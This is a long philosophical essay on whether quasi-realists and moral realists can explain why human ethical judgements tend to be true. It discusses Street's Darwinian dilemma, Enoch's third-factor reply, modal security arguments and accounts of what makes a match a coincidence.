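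It is hard to find a stage at which the villagers commit themselves to anything new. If Blackburn's account is correct, they don't do so even at the last stage, where they introduce mind-independence, which causes trouble for realists. They are only putting into words something that was true of them from the beginning, namely that they hated the beatings whether or not other people did. The words they add at the earlier stages don't commit them to anything new either. Golub accepts step 1 and thinks Dreier has made a strong case for it.

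For step 2, Dreier claims that the only challenges one can raise to the original attitudes are ethical. We can ask a villager to justify his hatred of the beatings, and he could point to the donkey's pain if he had the words. We can also ask a psychologist how the villager came to hate them. Once we have both answers, there seems to be no further question about how his hatred came to *match* anything, just as people don't normally ask why their love of swimming is accurate.

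### Beliefs all along

Golub rejects step 2. Dreier needs minimalism to get from the villagers' cry to their talk of truth and fact. But if minimalism is correct, the villager's hatred of the beatings was already a belief that they are wrong, even before he could say so, and having that belief amounted to thinking it true. So someone could already have asked why the villagers' beliefs were mostly true, though the villagers didn't yet have the words to ask. In that case Dreier is right that the later stages add nothing, but only because the problem was there at the start. Golub concludes that quasi-realists had a reliability challenge of their own, rather than one taken over from realists, and that it became visible when they began to talk like realists.

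Quasi-realists can't avoid the reliability challenge by pointing out that ethical beliefs are also desire-like. If everyone who believed it was cold outside automatically wanted a coat, we would still want to know why people were so often right about the cold.

Schechter goes further in an unpublished paper, arguing that even expressivists who refuse to call ethical attitudes true or false can allow that some are mistaken, as when someone hates a harmless stranger. They could then ask how we came to have attitudes that are mostly not mistaken. Golub doesn't pursue this, but if Schechter is right, early expressivists were wrong to think they had no such questions to answer. Dreier would presumably say that calling an attitude mistaken is just expressing an attitude against it. Even if so, when we disapprove of most of the attitudes people might have had and approve of most of those they do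 have, the difference still seems to need explaining.

Dreier thinks the argument shows that quasi-realists are immune to the challenge, but he isn't wholly satisfied with it because he also wants to know why they are. He tentatively suggests that it is because they can explain what it is to have an ethical thought without mentioning ethical facts. By itself, this seems to make matters worse. We would be more puzzled by John and Judy's meetings if we learned that neither had any influence on where the other went. The suggestion helps only if it gives us a reason to expect less of an explanation in ethics than elsewhere, which is how Golub later uses it.

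### No facts, no coincidence?

Some philosophers think quasi-realists avoid the coincidence because they don't take on any robust metaphysical commitments. Matthew Bedke argued in 2013 that this spares them the non-naturalist's epistemological troubles. *Le quasi-réalisme et l'argument de la coïncidence*, an article in *Dialogue*, contains a similar reply to Street, that there is no coincidence without robust facts. The idea is attractive because a coincidence requires two things. Non-naturalists believe in both our attitudes and a realm of ethical facts, so they have to explain why the two match, whereas quasi-realists seem to have only the attitudes.

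Golub thinks that minimalists can't argue this way. Minimalists say that calling something a fact never adds anything, whether the subject is cruelty or the weather, so they don't treat ethical facts as a thin or second-rate kind of fact. If minimalism removed the need to explain why we are right about ethics, it would also remove the need to explain why we are right about temperature. But it makes sense to ask why we are right about temperature, and we know the answer. Golub adds that even if minimalism did help, this would not be an advantage of expressivism in particular, because Ronald Dworkin and T. M. Scanlon, who are not expressivists, understand their commitment to ethical facts in a similarly deflationary way.

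Bedke could reply by appealing to Blackburn's contrast between robust representation and merely speaking of facts. If beliefs about temperature robustly represent the world and ethical beliefs don't, quasi-realists may treat the two cases differently, but they would rely on this contrast and not on minimalism.

But a coincidence doesn't always require robust facts. Suppose that a woman inherits a house from an aunt she never met and finds everything in it exactly to her taste. She would be surprised, even if she didn't believe in robust facts about what is pretty. She would not be surprised if she had grown up in the house and acquired her taste there. Our own situation is more like this second case. Our ethical attitudes and the standards by which we assess them come from the same upbringing and evolutionary history, so we should expect to approve of most of our attitudes. Yet this explains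 only why we *think* we are right. Members of a slave-owning society would approve of their own attitudes for the same reason, and quasi-realists believe that those people were wrong.

### Having an attitude and endorsing it

Sinclair and Chamberlain agree with Golub that Dreier's argument fails, but they correct one detail. They hold that *endorsing* an ethical attitude, rather than merely having it, involves thinking it true. To endorse an attitude is to take it to be appropriate for oneself and for others in a similar situation. Peter, who grew up in a strict household, still disapproves of dancing on Sundays but considers his disapproval silly, so he has an attitude that he doesn't endorse. Someone else might endorse an attitude that she doesn't have, for instance because she is too depressed to feel the concern she thinks her friends deserve.

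This means the reliability challenge can be raised even about the villagers. The attitudes that people have, or would have after careful reflection, might not be the ones they endorse. If the two generally match, it makes sense to ask why they do.

However, the distinction between having an ethical judgement and endorsing it fits awkwardly with minimalism. On the simplest version of expressivism, Peter's disapproval of dancing on Sundays *is* the belief that it is wrong, and for a minimalist, to believe that it is wrong is to believe that this is true. So Peter must think it true, which he would deny. Quasi-realists can avoid this result by saying that disapproval doesn't count as an ethical judgement until the person endorses it. That seems right about Peter, but it means that everyone endorses all of their own ethical judgements, so there is again no difference between having a judgement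 and endorsing it.

The question stays open if it is about a way of forming judgements. Peter can wonder whether a year of careful reflection would leave him endorsing things he now rejects. He can think that some of his neighbours have reflected carefully and reached the wrong conclusion about capital punishment. So he can recognise that a method might lead people to false beliefs, even though he can't pick out any of his present beliefs as false. Sinclair and Chamberlain's objection therefore works better against the view that there is no mechanism-focused challenge than against the view that there is no content-focused one.

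### Could careful people be wrong?

Quasi-realists could still answer the challenge quickly if careful reflection were bound to lead to the truth. Some constructivists hold that it is, because they think that what makes an act wrong is that we would condemn it after reflecting in the right way. But most people assume that even their most careful ethical beliefs could be false, and quasi-realists want to preserve this assumption, along with the assumption that an act isn't wrong just because someone has carefully concluded that it is. They can consistently add that careful people are *generally* right, just as a good thermometer is generally right even though its readings don't determine the temperature.

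Blackburn explains the thought that one may be mistaken by appealing to the possibility of improvement. People have attitudes to ways of forming attitudes. For instance, Anna may think that nobody should form opinions of others from hearsay, and then notice that she distrusts her new neighbours only because of rumours. If she gives up her distrust, her attitudes fit together better by her own standards. When she admits that one of her ethical beliefs could be false, she is admitting that improvements of this kind might lead her to give it up.

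Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this account gives each quasi-realist a strange privilege, because she must hold that other people can be fundamentally wrong about ethics but that she can't. Suppose that Anna, a quasi-realist, has a *stable* belief, meaning one that no change she would regard as an improvement would lead her to give up. If being mistaken is having a belief that improvement would remove, Anna can't be mistaken about this one. But Ben, who began with different standards, may have a stable belief that contradicts hers, and Anna will say that he is mistaken even though his belief is stable.

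Blackburn replied in 2009 that quasi-realists explain what people are doing when they worry about being wrong, without defining error. Sinclair and Chamberlain side with him. Whether a stable belief must be true is an ethical question, and Anna can answer no. She might say that if her standards had been bad enough to start with, improving her attitudes by those standards would not have helped, and that this could be true of her as well as Ben.

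This reply seems right, as long as quasi-realists keep to it. Sinclair and Chamberlain come close to departing from it. They say that to ask whether an ethical belief is true is to ask whether it would be required by an ideal set of attitudes, the set that results from taking every opportunity for improvement. They deny that this is a definition of truth. But if Anna thinks that the ideal set requires a belief, it is hard to see how she could also think that the belief might be false. Egan's problem returns if "improvement" means improvement by Anna's own standards, but not if it means changes that really are for the better, because Anna has no guarantee that her standards pick those out.

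The more seriously quasi-realists take the possibility of error, the more they have to explain. They can't say that careful reflection makes ethical beliefs true, or that evolution gave us a faculty for detecting ethical facts, as it gave us a sense of heat. Sinclair and Chamberlain think that the evidence is against such a faculty, and that expressivists would have to reject it anyway, because they deny that ethical judgements have the function of tracking facts.

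## How can quasi-realists explain the reliability of ethical judgement?

Golub thinks quasi-realists can explain why ethical judgements are generally true by pointing to facts about our psychology and history, without supposing that we have a faculty for detecting ethical facts. People tend to form true ethical beliefs when they attend to the relevant facts, deliberate carefully and avoid certain biases, and some kinds of upbringing foster good judgement. Golub's main example is evolutionary. We seem to have inherited tendencies to value reciprocity and to disvalue pain. Since reciprocity is good and pain is bad, it is no surprise that people with these tendencies ended up with many true ethical beliefs.

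A woman who values reciprocity will tend to think that she should repay her brother's loan, that the neighbour who kept her ladder all summer shouldn't refuse to lend her his saw, and that guests who never cook should at least wash up. If reciprocity is good, these beliefs are mostly true, and a single tendency explains why she holds them all. So Golub can claim to have met Dreier's demand for a unified explanation.

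But the explanation doesn't explain the two matches it starts from, between our valuing reciprocity and its being good, and between our disvaluing pain and its being bad. A critic can grant that these are less striking than the many matches they help to explain, and still ask why evolution gave us tendencies that lead to the truth. Our ancestors presumably did better if they returned favours and avoided injury, but that doesn't explain why what helped them was also good. Golub accepts that quasi-realists have no deeper explanation, and argues that nobody should expect one.

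### What ethical thought is for

The argument rests on what Golub calls the Negative Functional Thesis, the claim that normative concepts do not have the function of tracking normative facts, or facts of any other kind. "Function" has roughly its biological sense. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, since we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Similarly, concepts of a certain kind have a tracking function if people came to have them because those concepts varied with some feature of the world. Blackburn and Gibbard deny that ethical concepts have such a function. They think we have ethical concepts because they help us convey and stabilise the attitudes that guide our actions, and so help us coordinate. Philosophers still dispute whether evolutionary history determines what a thought represents, and Golub doesn't want the thesis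 to depend on the outcome. The broader form of the thesis is therefore that ethical thought is not representational in the sense given by the best naturalistic theory of representation, whatever that theory turns out to be.

When a stove is hot, its heat explains why we believe it is hot. If we couldn't explain our beliefs about temperature in this way, we would have reason to worry, because our sense of heat is for detecting heat. Golub thinks we have no such reason in ethics, and that an explanation seems to be missing only because we apply a standard that belongs to subjects like temperature. Subjectivists can easily explain why our ethical judgements match the ethical facts, but Golub thinks no explanation was missing.

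Astrologers might seem able to use the same defence. They could say that certain character traits lead people to form astrological beliefs, that these traits are stable, and that they correspond to the basic truths of astrology. We would rightly reply that astrologers must explain how the planets affect people's opinions. Golub agrees, and thinks the thesis explains why. Astrological thought probably has a tracking function, even though there are no astrological facts to track, because it plausibly comes from general mental mechanisms for detecting agents or finding the causes of natural events. So we may demand a tracking explanation from astrologers but not from quasi-realists.

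It is doubtful that the function of a kind of thought determines whether its reliability needs explaining. Suppose historians discovered that courtiers invented astrology as a game, and that it spread because it gave strangers something to talk about. Astrological thought would then have no tracking function. Yet if horoscopes turned out to be mostly right, we would still want to know how, and learning about astrology's origins would only make their accuracy more puzzling.

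Golub could answer that we can check the rhyme against eclipses we observe independently, whereas we can check our ethical beliefs against the ethical facts only by thinking about ethics. This may be why most people find the match in ethics less remarkable. But this concerns how we find things out, whereas the Negative Functional Thesis concerns why we have ethical concepts. If the thesis is true, it undercuts the question of how our minds detect goodness, since that question presupposes that they do. It also explains why quasi-realists have no tracking explanation to offer. But it may still be puzzling that we have tendencies that lead to the truth when we might have had others.

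### An explanation through grounds

Sinclair and Chamberlain agree that quasi-realists can't give a tracking explanation and needn't try, but they think Golub stops too soon. We can still explain why careful reflection tends to produce true beliefs, in three steps:

1. The ethical features of things depend on certain of their base features, such as their capacity to cause pain or to promote survival.
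2. Well-informed, impartial reflection generally makes us aware of those base features.
3. When we become aware of them in this way, we generally form fitting ethical judgements in response.

Maria manages a care home where the night staff want to sedate residents who wander. She wonders whether this would be wrong. According to the first step, the answer depends on things like what the drugs do to the residents and whether the residents have agreed to take them. According to the second, reflection makes her aware of these things. She reads that the drugs leave old people unsteady and confused, hears from two residents that they like to walk at night, and asks herself what she would think of the plan if she were a resident. According to the third, she disapproves of the plan because of what she has found. Her judgement is true, and not by luck, because she has responded to what makes the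 plan wrong.

Her deputy, Paul, also thinks the plan is wrong, but only because his sister-in-law called it a disgrace. His judgement doesn't depend on the effects of the drugs, and he would have agreed with her even if they had been harmless. If he settles every question this way, he will be right only as often as she is.

Even a careful person can go wrong if the first step is mistaken. Suppose Maria responds only to the residents' comfort, when their consent matters too. She will probably still be right about the sedatives, which are both unpleasant and unwanted. But if a resident refuses painkillers because she wants to be alert when her daughter visits, Maria may conclude that she should slip them into the woman's tea. Sinclair and Chamberlain make the point schematically. We currently think that ethical truths depend on certain features, XYZ. If they really depend on ABC, then even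 our careful judgements aren't generally true, or are generally true only by a startling coincidence.

The second step could also fail, for instance if impartial reflection tends to obscure what it is like to live as someone else does. Sinclair and Chamberlain welcome these possibilities because, unlike constructivists, they don't think any method is guaranteed to lead to the truth.

The first and third steps include ethical claims about what makes things wrong and which responses are fitting, so Köhler would assign much of this explanation to ethics. The explanation is none the worse for that, because anyone answering the reliability challenge may rely on ethical claims, just as opticians rely on observation to explain why our eyes are reliable. However, *If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing* endorses Berker's argument that expressivists have trouble making sense even of simple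 explanations like "Kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them". If expressivists can't make sense of these, they can't take the first step.

The comparison with eyesight is only partly apt. Just as an optician can explain why we would have seen a chair wherever it had stood, Sinclair and Chamberlain can explain why Maria would have reached a different verdict if the drugs had been harmless and the residents had asked for them. But they can't explain why she would have had the right standards whatever those had been. They rely on the premises that suffering and consent matter and that people like Maria respond to them as if they matter, but they don't connect the two premises.

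Golub's unexplained match therefore reappears in the third step. Someone who didn't care about the residents could learn everything Maria learned and still approve of the plan. Maria's response is the fitting one, but the three steps don't explain why we tend to have fitting responses instead of others. Sinclair and Chamberlain reply that anyone who demands a further explanation is generalising illegitimately from other subjects, and that ordinary people probably don't assume that ethical reliability needs an explanation in terms of robust tracking. So, like Golub, they end up challenging the demand for an explanation, but only after explaining why careful reflection does better than hearsay, and why a tendency to disvalue pain, which makes us notice what hurts people, should be a good guide to what is wrong.

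### "I believe it because it is so"

If Maria has responded to what makes the plan wrong, it seems she could say, "I think it's wrong because it is wrong." Claims like this matter because we tend to give up beliefs that we can't explain in some such way. Gibbard imagined learning that scientists had made up the theory of evolution, hoping to take over the cultural role of priests, and that the supposed traces of evolution had nothing to do with it. If we learned this, we would stop believing in evolution. Sinclair (2012), in *Expressivist Explanations*, concludes that a person knows something only if the fact she knows can explain her judgement. That seems too strong. As Schechter points out, someone who sees a pot of water on the stove can know that it will boil, although the future boiling doesn't explain her belief. Still, people do explain their ethical judgements as Maria does, and quasi-realists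 want to make sense of these explanations.

Quasi-realists can't take Maria to mean that wrongness acted on her mind. Sinclair suggests that an ethical word used in this way *points to* the base features in virtue of which the speaker applies it. Maria is in effect saying that she thinks the plan wrong because it would confuse and endanger people who haven't agreed to it. This is a testable psychological claim. But "wrong" doesn't *mean* "dangerous and unwanted" when she uses it, since people with other standards use the word in the same sense to point to other features. Schechter expects robust realists, who are non-naturalists, to treat moral explanations in much the same way. They would say that, strictly speaking, Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explained what he did, not his depravity.

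When what Maria says is true, her judgement is "true-to-form", meaning that it results from the features that she thinks should produce it. Paul's judgement isn't, if he agrees that hearsay is a bad basis for ethical opinions. But a person with terrible standards can also judge true to form. A slave-owner who believes that ancestry settles who may own whom can say that he thinks slavery is permissible because it is permissible. Sinclair admits that explanations like this can sound like "mere table-thumping". The rest of us will reject the slave-owner's explanation, because accepting an explanation involves accepting what it cites, and slavery isn't permissible. He can still be true to form, though, because that requires only that his judgements agree with his standards. For his judgements to be reliable, the standards have to be right too. Sinclair and Chamberlain blur this difference when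 they conclude that careful reflection makes us sensitive to "what we take to be" the grounds of moral truth, since reliability requires sensitivity to the actual grounds.

### Could we easily have been wrong?

Some philosophers think an explanation of our reliability should also show that we couldn't easily have been wrong. In *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, Faraci (2019) describes the two tests they use. Beliefs are *sensitive* if they would have tracked the truth had it been different, and *safe* if they track the truth in the possible worlds most similar to ours.

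Golub argues, following Justin Clarke-Doane, that the evolutionary explanation gives us as much of both as we can reasonably expect. If reciprocity is good, it is necessarily good, so there is no nearby world where we value it and it isn't good. And because evolution has influenced our values, we couldn't easily have had very different ones. In nearby worlds our ancestors presumably evolved the same way, so we still value reciprocity and disvalue pain.

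Golub notes that any explanation of our reliability would secure sensitivity here, because the necessity of ethical truths is enough to guarantee it. Sensitivity can be harder to secure for judgements about particular kinds of act. Sinclair's example is Gilbert, who judges that setting fire to cats is wrong. If it weren't wrong, the base facts would have to be different, and perhaps fire wouldn't hurt cats. If Gilbert objects to the pain, he would then stop thinking it wrong. If he objects only because scripture forbids it, he would still think it wrong, so his actual judgement is true but not sensitive. The explanation through grounds can show that careful people are usually more like the Gilbert who objects to the pain.

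Safety is harder to secure, because people with the same inherited tendencies can reach very different ethical judgements. Slave-owning societies inherited much the same tendencies as we did. They returned favours among themselves and disliked pain, yet they discounted the pain of slaves. It also isn't clear that careful reflection would have corrected them, since Aristotle thought hard about slavery and defended it. Sinclair and Chamberlain could answer, plausibly, that he wasn't impartial. But they say that explanations of this type avoid being empty as long as we specify the method independently of its leading to the truth, so they can't conclude that his reflection was partial merely because it led him to a false judgement.

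These tests may not be what matters. Golub doubts that an explanation must show our beliefs to be safe, since we can explain unlikely events. Doctors explain a patient's paresis by untreated latent syphilis, although only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis. Passing both tests wouldn't be enough either. A family might have a hereditary quirk of the brain that makes them all believe that 8,633 is not a prime number. They are right, they couldn't easily have believed otherwise, and the number couldn't have been prime, but it is still a coincidence that the quirk gave them a true belief. We want to know that our beliefs and the facts are connected by more than accident. Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, argues that expressivists can secure such a connection and so explain the reliability of moral judgements.

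### A community with opposite attitudes

On an imaginary island, people value rank above everything. They admire those who take without repaying and think the pain of inferiors doesn't matter. Their ethical talk coordinates them well, since everybody knows who must give way to whom. If asked why their ethical beliefs are mostly true, an islander who has read Golub can say that the islanders inherited a tendency to honour rank, and that honouring rank is good. An islander who prefers Sinclair and Chamberlain can say that rightness depends on rank, that careful reflection makes people aware of who outranks whom, and that they respond fittingly. If we ask why honouring rank should lead to the truth, both can reply that ethical thought doesn't have a tracking function.

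Quasi-realists will answer that the islanders' explanations are false, because pain matters whoever suffers it. This reply is fair as far as it goes, since two parties can give the same kind of explanation without both being right. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat can explain why his flat map is accurate, and that doesn't make us doubt our own explanation of why globes are accurate.

Golub, in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, defends this reply against Matti Eklund, who imagines a "Bad Guy" whose attitudes lead him to call torturing babies right. Eklund objects that, for quasi-realists, Bad Guy speaks just as properly as we do, and there are no genuine facts about which he is mistaken. Golub replies that this confuses speaking properly with speaking truly. Bad Guy is sincere and uses "right" correctly, but what he says is false. The same is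 true of the islanders. Because their ethical words guide action as ours do, an expressivist can say that they share our concepts and really disagree with us, and which of us is correct is a question for ethics. Golub concedes that an "alarming symmetry" may remain, since the islanders can offer similar arguments for their own verdicts, but regards this as the traditional challenge from disagreement, which every form of realism faces.

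However, the symmetry also matters for explaining our reliability. We can explain how we, and not the believer in a flat Earth, came to be right about the planet's shape. Astronomers and sailors observed things they wouldn't have seen if the Earth had been flat. Quasi-realists have no comparable account of how we, and not the islanders, came to have the right values. They can't appeal to the coordinating function of ethical thought because, as Golub admits in a note to the earlier paper, other evaluative tendencies would have served it equally well. Careful reflection doesn't settle the matter either. If impartial reflection involves giving everyone's pain equal weight, the islanders don't practise it and won't see why they should.

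In the later paper, Golub recommends that expressivists accept a form of naturalism, on which goodness is identical with or fully constituted by some natural property. On this view, claiming that goodness is related to a natural property in this way is itself making a normative judgement. Goodness could then be among the causes of our beliefs about it, which Golub thinks allows naturalists to explain our reliability better. But the islanders could identify goodness with high rank, which has surely shaped their beliefs too. The earlier note raises the same problem. Even if normative facts influenced our evaluative tendencies, this wouldn't give us enough insight into why we ended up with tendencies that lead to the truth, when others would have coordinated us just as well.

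Mähringer (2023), in *Reason monolithism*, makes a similar point against relaxed realists like Scanlon. He argues that they can establish only "perspectival mind-independence" unless they make a further assumption about the nature of reason as a cognitive faculty. Quasi-realists may not mind this result, because they think we always rely on some ethical perspective when we judge what is independent of us. But they also think the islanders' perspective is mistaken. Schechter uses "Non-Plenitude" for the claim that only a few of the many coherent practices of moral assessment are correct. Quasi-realists who make this claim in their own terms must say that our practice is one of the correct ones, or close to one, which is more remarkable the fewer correct practices there are.

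Quasi-realists could accept that we were lucky to become reliable judges of ethical questions. Someone raised by kind and sensible parents was lucky to have them, but she needn't trust her judgement any less because of that. However, we can explain why her parents made her a good judge only because we already take their values to be good. If the values of a whole species are in question, we can't appeal to wiser parents, and quasi-realists have to leave the luck unexplained.

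## How do realists explain the reliability of ethical judgement?

Realists also think that the islanders are wrong to honour rank above everything, and that pain matters whoever suffers it. They hold that such judgements represent ethical facts, so they need to explain how our judgements came to match those facts. Sharon Street argued that realists have no acceptable explanation, and later made a similar argument against quasi-realists.

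### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced our values. The influence is indirect. Our ancestors inherited a tendency, which chimpanzees seem to share, to feel that one favour calls for another, rather than the judgement that one ought to return favours. Such tendencies then shaped the judgements we now make. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called on to kill offspring that weren't theirs, and our considered ethical judgements would presumably have been different too.

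Realists have to explain how this influence is related to ethical truth. If the two are unrelated, then letting selection shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could have arrived only by luck, so most of our ethical judgements are probably false. Street argues that if selection has distorted all our ethical judgements, reflection won't bring us any closer to the truth, because we can assess ethical judgements only by relying on others.

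If realists say instead that there is a connection, Street thinks they must hold that selection favoured people who could recognise ethical truths. This "tracking account" is a scientific hypothesis, and the "adaptive link account" is a simpler rival. On the rival account, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because the judgement led them to do so, whether or not it was true. This account doesn't need to explain how recognising an ethical truth would have helped anyone survive. Noticing a fire helps you survive because fire can burn you, but ethical facts as non-naturalists understand them can't affect you. The adaptive link account also explains our mistakes better. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and selection could easily have encouraged this, but realists who think the tendency misleads us can't say that it evolved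 because it showed us the truth.

Perhaps our grasp of ethical truth, like our ability to do astrophysics, is a by-product of some other ability that selection favoured. Street answers that if this other ability already included some grasp of ethical truth, realists have to explain how that came about. If it didn't, Street argues, it would be very surprising for such a specialised capacity to arise by accident, just as it would be for eyes to evolve as a by-product of something unrelated to sight.

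### Ethical facts as causes

Naturalists can resist the claim that ethical facts have no effects. Suppose, as a very simple theory, that for an experience to be bad is just for it to be painful. Pain has causes and effects, and our ancestors did better if they could tell when their children were in pain. So when a mother sees that her son has scalded his hand and thinks it bad, on this theory the badness helps to cause her belief. Dreier gave the same kind of explanation for our beliefs about temperature. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to such a tracking relation between ethical beliefs and ethical facts are flawed.

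Street thinks that naturalists still face the problem, because they rely on ethical judgements they already accept to find out which natural property badness is, and selection has shaped those judgements too. If badness is really one natural property, naturalists must explain why our judgements led us to that property and not to another. It is even harder to believe that our ancestors had more children because they could detect identities between natural and ethical properties.

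A naturalist might reply that our attitudes determine which property our word "bad" refers to, so it is no coincidence that we have identified badness correctly. But the islanders' attitudes would determine what their word refers to in the same way. When they said that an inferior's pain wasn't bad, they would be talking about a different property instead of making a mistake. Street doesn't count this as realism, because it provides no standard, independent of both communities' attitudes, by which either could be wrong. Causal contact can explain why we are good at telling which experiences are painful, but naturalists who want to say that the islanders are mistaken about badness still have to explain why we are not.

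### A third factor

Non-naturalists can't appeal to causal contact. But Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, suggests a connection that Street's dilemma overlooks. Two things can be correlated although neither affects the other, if something else is linked to both. Enoch proposes that this third factor is survival. In outline:

1. Selection has shaped our ethical beliefs so that we tend to approve of what promotes survival.
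2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. So what promotes survival is, in general, at least somewhat good.
4. So we tend to approve of what is good.

Enoch calls this a "pre-established harmony", after Leibniz's theory that mind and body agree without acting on each other because God arranged them that way. Enoch's version doesn't need God. For example, a father may believe that he should feed his baby partly because people who tended to believe this kept their children alive and so passed the tendency on. His belief is true partly because feeding the baby keeps it alive, and survival is good. Other realists have chosen different third factors. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, relies on the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad.

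Street complains that such explanations beg the question by assuming an ethical claim, but anyone answering the reliability challenge may do that. *Striking coincidences* (Hopster 2019) raises a more serious objection. Killing a rival's offspring and cheating one's group can also promote survival, and Enoch's premises don't explain why we came to condemn these ways of surviving and approve of others. Enoch claims only that we are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, but most realists think we do better than that. They could add more third factors, though Hopster warns that this will look ad hoc if their only reason is to answer Street.

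Enoch's explanation also relies on a match, since selection favoured survival and survival happens to be good. As with Golub's appeal to reciprocity and pain, this match explains many others but is itself unexplained. If survival had been worthless, we would apparently still have valued it.

### What could an explanation add?

Most realists will say that survival couldn't have been worthless, since basic ethical truths are necessary. If so, it isn't obvious what Enoch's explanation is missing. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, raises this question about mathematics and applies the answer to ethics.

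Clarke-Doane begins with a theory that even Hartry Field thinks meets the challenge. On this theory, every consistent body of mathematics is true of some mathematical objects, so mathematicians would still have been right if they had believed something different but consistent. Clarke-Doane argues that the theory helps because it shows that our mathematical beliefs are safe. Beliefs can be unsafe if either the beliefs or the truths could easily have been different while the other stayed the same. But necessary truths couldn't have been different, and evolution may have made our most basic mathematical beliefs more or less inevitable. If so, a realist who thinks that only one consistent theory is true can also show that our beliefs are safe.

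A realist about ethics can argue in the same way as Golub does on behalf of quasi-realists. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) defend the principle behind this reply. It is roughly that if information undermines our beliefs without being evidence that they are false, it does so by giving us reason to doubt that they are safe or sensitive.

The history of slavery suggests that many of our ethical beliefs could easily have been different. But even where they couldn't, the modal reply seems incomplete. Berry, in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, imagines that wherever intelligence evolves, natural selection favours people who think they should be exactly twice as generous to their immediate family as to others. If that ratio is also necessarily correct, these people couldn't easily have been wrong about generosity. Yet we would still want to know how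 selection, which had nothing to do with ethical truth, arrived at the correct ratio. Clarke-Doane can explain why these people wouldn't easily lose their correct belief, but not why the belief that evolution gave them is correct.

### Calculating the odds

This match need not have been unlikely, so we can't call it a coincidence on that ground. If a quiz contestant answers twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the odds against her getting them all right are about a million to one, since there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. We can calculate this because we know how she chose her answers. No such random process determined whether cruelty is wrong. If it is necessarily wrong, the probability that it is wrong is 1, and if evolution was certain to make us think so, the probability that our belief would match the truth is also 1.

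Street compares our situation to a lottery and gets long odds by counting all the values we can imagine. Hopster objects that the odds depend on which possibilities we count, as they do with ordinary coincidences. For example, when lightning struck St Peter's Basilica on the day Pope Benedict XVI announced his resignation in 2013, some people suspected a hoax or a sign from God. The strike seems less remarkable once we consider that lightning flashes about forty times a second around the world, so some flashes are bound to seem meaningful.

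Realists have proposed several ways of counting fewer possibilities. William FitzPatrick argues that many of Street's imaginary values aren't intelligible as values. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that the most basic moral truths are conceptual truths, so anyone who denies them is conceptually confused. Hopster replies that realists need a theory to support such claims. They also need to explain why our judgements fall within the smaller range. If the basic moral truths are conceptual, for instance, we can ask how we came to have the right concepts. And the islanders' values are intelligible, so restricting the range to intelligible values doesn't explain why we have ours and not theirs.

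In *Our Reliability Is In Principle Explainable*, Baras uses probabilities to defend realism. Suppose two coins land the same way a hundred times in a row. We would still be puzzled if we learned the angle and speed of each toss, because that combination of conditions would itself be very unlikely. Baras concludes that we want an explanation that makes the match highly probable and isn't itself improbable. Now suppose the first coin has two heads. It had to land heads every time, so we need only explain why the second coin did too, and learning that it was heavily weighted towards heads would be enough.

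Baras thinks that necessary truths are like the coin with two heads. Let A be the fact that we hold our basic ethical beliefs, B the conjunction of the corresponding ethical truths, and E an explanation of our beliefs. If B is necessary, its probability is 1, and so

P(A and B | E) = P(A | E)

Whatever makes it probable that we hold our ethical beliefs therefore makes it equally probable that we hold them and they are true. Realists only have to explain why we hold these beliefs, and they can leave that to scientists.

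This explanation seems too easy, because realists on the island could explain their reliability in the same way. Baras accepts that the method works whatever one's basic ethical commitments are, and admits to sometimes suspecting that something must have gone wrong. Schechter's example of the New York subway suggests what it might be. Suppose the number of passengers was prime on every day in March. We could explain why each person did or didn't travel without explaining why the totals were always prime. Baras replies that we are dissatisfied because it was so improbable that people's separate reasons would produce such totals. If something had made exactly those journeys highly probable, the primes might still seem mysterious, but Baras doubts that the mystery would give us a reason to revise our beliefs.

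Baras concedes that striking coincidences among necessary facts would seriously undermine this account, but hasn't found a convincing example. Berry offers one from mathematics. Mathematicians noticed that they could add up certain numbers associated with the "monster", an enormous group of symmetries, to get the coefficients of a function in number theory. None of these numbers could have been different, and mathematicians could already prove the results on each side. They still thought the match needed explaining, and they looked for a connection and found a deep one. So we can want an explanation of a match that had to hold, and high probability can't be all we are looking for.

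### Coincidences with a common cause

Bhogal's *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* gives an account of coincidence that doesn't depend on probability. In one example, a boy throws two balls into the air, and they collide and fly off in different directions. The balls land on pianos on different balconies, and each strikes the high A. The collision helps to explain both notes, yet it is clearly a coincidence that they are the same. So it isn't enough for Enoch to find something that helps to explain both our beliefs and the ethical truths.

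Bhogal distinguishes between explaining why each ball struck a high A and explaining why both struck the same note. The best explanation of the match just describes the paths of the two balls again, so the match is a coincidence. In the eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. One could try to explain every birth separately, but biologists explain the pattern differently. Selection favours equal numbers of males and females at sexual maturity, and more boys than girls die young, so more boys are born. This explains why boys outnumbered girls every year without explaining the exact figures for any year, so the pattern, unlike the matching notes, isn't a coincidence.

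According to Bhogal, third-factor explanations are like the explanation of the two notes. Enoch can explain why the father believes he should feed his baby and why he should feed it, but he can explain why the father's belief matches the truth only by repeating these two explanations.

This is convincing about the belief that survival is good, but less convincing about beliefs that depend on it. Suppose parents discover that honey can kill babies. They will conclude that they shouldn't give honey to a baby, and the danger they discovered makes that conclusion true. If honey had been harmless, both their belief and the truth would have been different. So the danger explains why their belief matches the truth, not just why they hold it. Enoch has no similar explanation of why parents are right to value survival.

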